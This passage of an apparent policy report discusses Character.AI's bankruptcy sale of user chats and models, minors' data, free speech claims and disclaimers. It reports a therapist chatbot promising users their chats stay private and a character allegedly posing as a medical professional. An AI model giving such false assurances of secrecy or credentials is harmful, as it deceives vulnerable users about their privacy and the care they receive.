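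By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. Their dispute with the company is partly about what it had promised. California's attorney general says the company told consumers it would not sell their data (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

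The chatbots' messages also contained promises. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, one reply was "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," a line Jones quotes from the states' filing. A user who believed the character and never opened the privacy policy would have expected the opposite of what is now happening. A court that looked only at the policy would miss the more persuasive of the two statements. But the company could reply that the line was fiction, like the rest of its characters' dialogue.

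Character.ai announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Adult users' chats will move to the new owner so that these users can keep using their accounts and characters. The company says no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. The court is to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around the end of the month.

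Excluding minors' accounts would meet one of the states' main demands, but it would miss children whom the company never identified as minors. More than 2.1 million of its US accounts had a declared age under 18. The states argue that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led the company to record many other children as adults, and those children's chats would transfer along with the adults' chats.

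The models are also part of the sale. The company has disclosed that it trains them on users' conversations, and Jones notes that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from it. The states therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale as well. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data, including a case against the weight-loss company WW over children's information.

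For adults, the uncertainty is whether the buyer will have to honour requests to delete data. The November terms would not have required it to, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The company now says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy and safety standards, but users or states could enforce that commitment only if the contract or the court's order made it binding. An independent privacy ombudsman, appointed on 18 November, can advise the judge on what the order should contain.

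In a recent precedent, the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in bankruptcy in 2025. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale although five states still opposed it. The buyer was a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder that had committed to following the existing privacy policies. Smirks and Pangs could make a similar commitment, but 23andMe's customers at least knew who the buyer was.

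People with claims for past harm may recover little. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, someone whom a character harmed last year generally can't sue the new owner and must claim a share of what the old company has left. The two sales would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. People with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

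They may still have others to sue. Bankruptcy protects the company, but it doesn't automatically protect its founders, whom Kentucky has also sued, or Google, which Garcia named as a defendant. Kentucky can generally continue its case against the company too, but it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. This outcome is awkward for the design view, because the product that the states consider dangerous will probably stay in use while the company that designed it may have no money left to pay claims.

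### Free speech and adults' choice

On the make-believe account, many adults who enjoy hearing "I missed you" from a chatbot know that it is fiction. A law that removed the line would deprive them of that fiction to protect people who misread it, and a sudden change could also cause grief. This argument is strongest for a feature that the user asked for and can switch off. It does not justify a false promise of secrecy, because no one knowingly chooses to be deceived about that.

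In the United States, companies also make a constitutional argument. Character Technologies told the Florida court that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what chatbots write. Judge Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the ruling could affect how "millions of Americans" use AI to engage with ideas. The settlement left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

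Fiction normally has strong protection as speech, so the company has reason to describe its characters as fictional. If, as Mallory argues, chatbots' messages have no literal meaning, it is harder to say whose speech a court would protect. But readers could still have a right to receive the messages. Even then, an age check or a rule about selling chat logs is much easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a ban on particular sentences. The First Amendment also doesn't give companies a general right to deceive customers about what they sell.

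Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies tests how far disclaimers can protect a chatbot company from liability. The state objects to "Emilie", a character that allegedly presented itself as a medical professional and had more than 45,000 interactions with users by mid-April 2026. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the defence is that users can't reasonably claim to have relied on an interaction that the company told them was fictional. But the state's claim rests on a medical licensing law. If that law forbids presenting oneself as a doctor, the state may not have to show that any user believed Emilie.

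Critics object that disclosure lets companies keep the design that creates the problem. The law firm Kelley Drye quotes a state bill whose findings call teenagers' deaths "the direct result of design choices" by companies that simulate intimacy. The bill would restrict children's access to companions instead of relying on a notice. OpenAI and the child safety group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure with protections for under-18s, including a ban on selling their data. Some critics saw the measure as a way to avoid stricter rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

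A legislature that prefers disclosure could still require more informative notices. American courts are most likely to uphold required notices that are factual and uncontroversial. "This companion has no feelings" might fail that test, but a checkable statement such as "This app did not run between your messages" would be more likely to pass wherever it is true.
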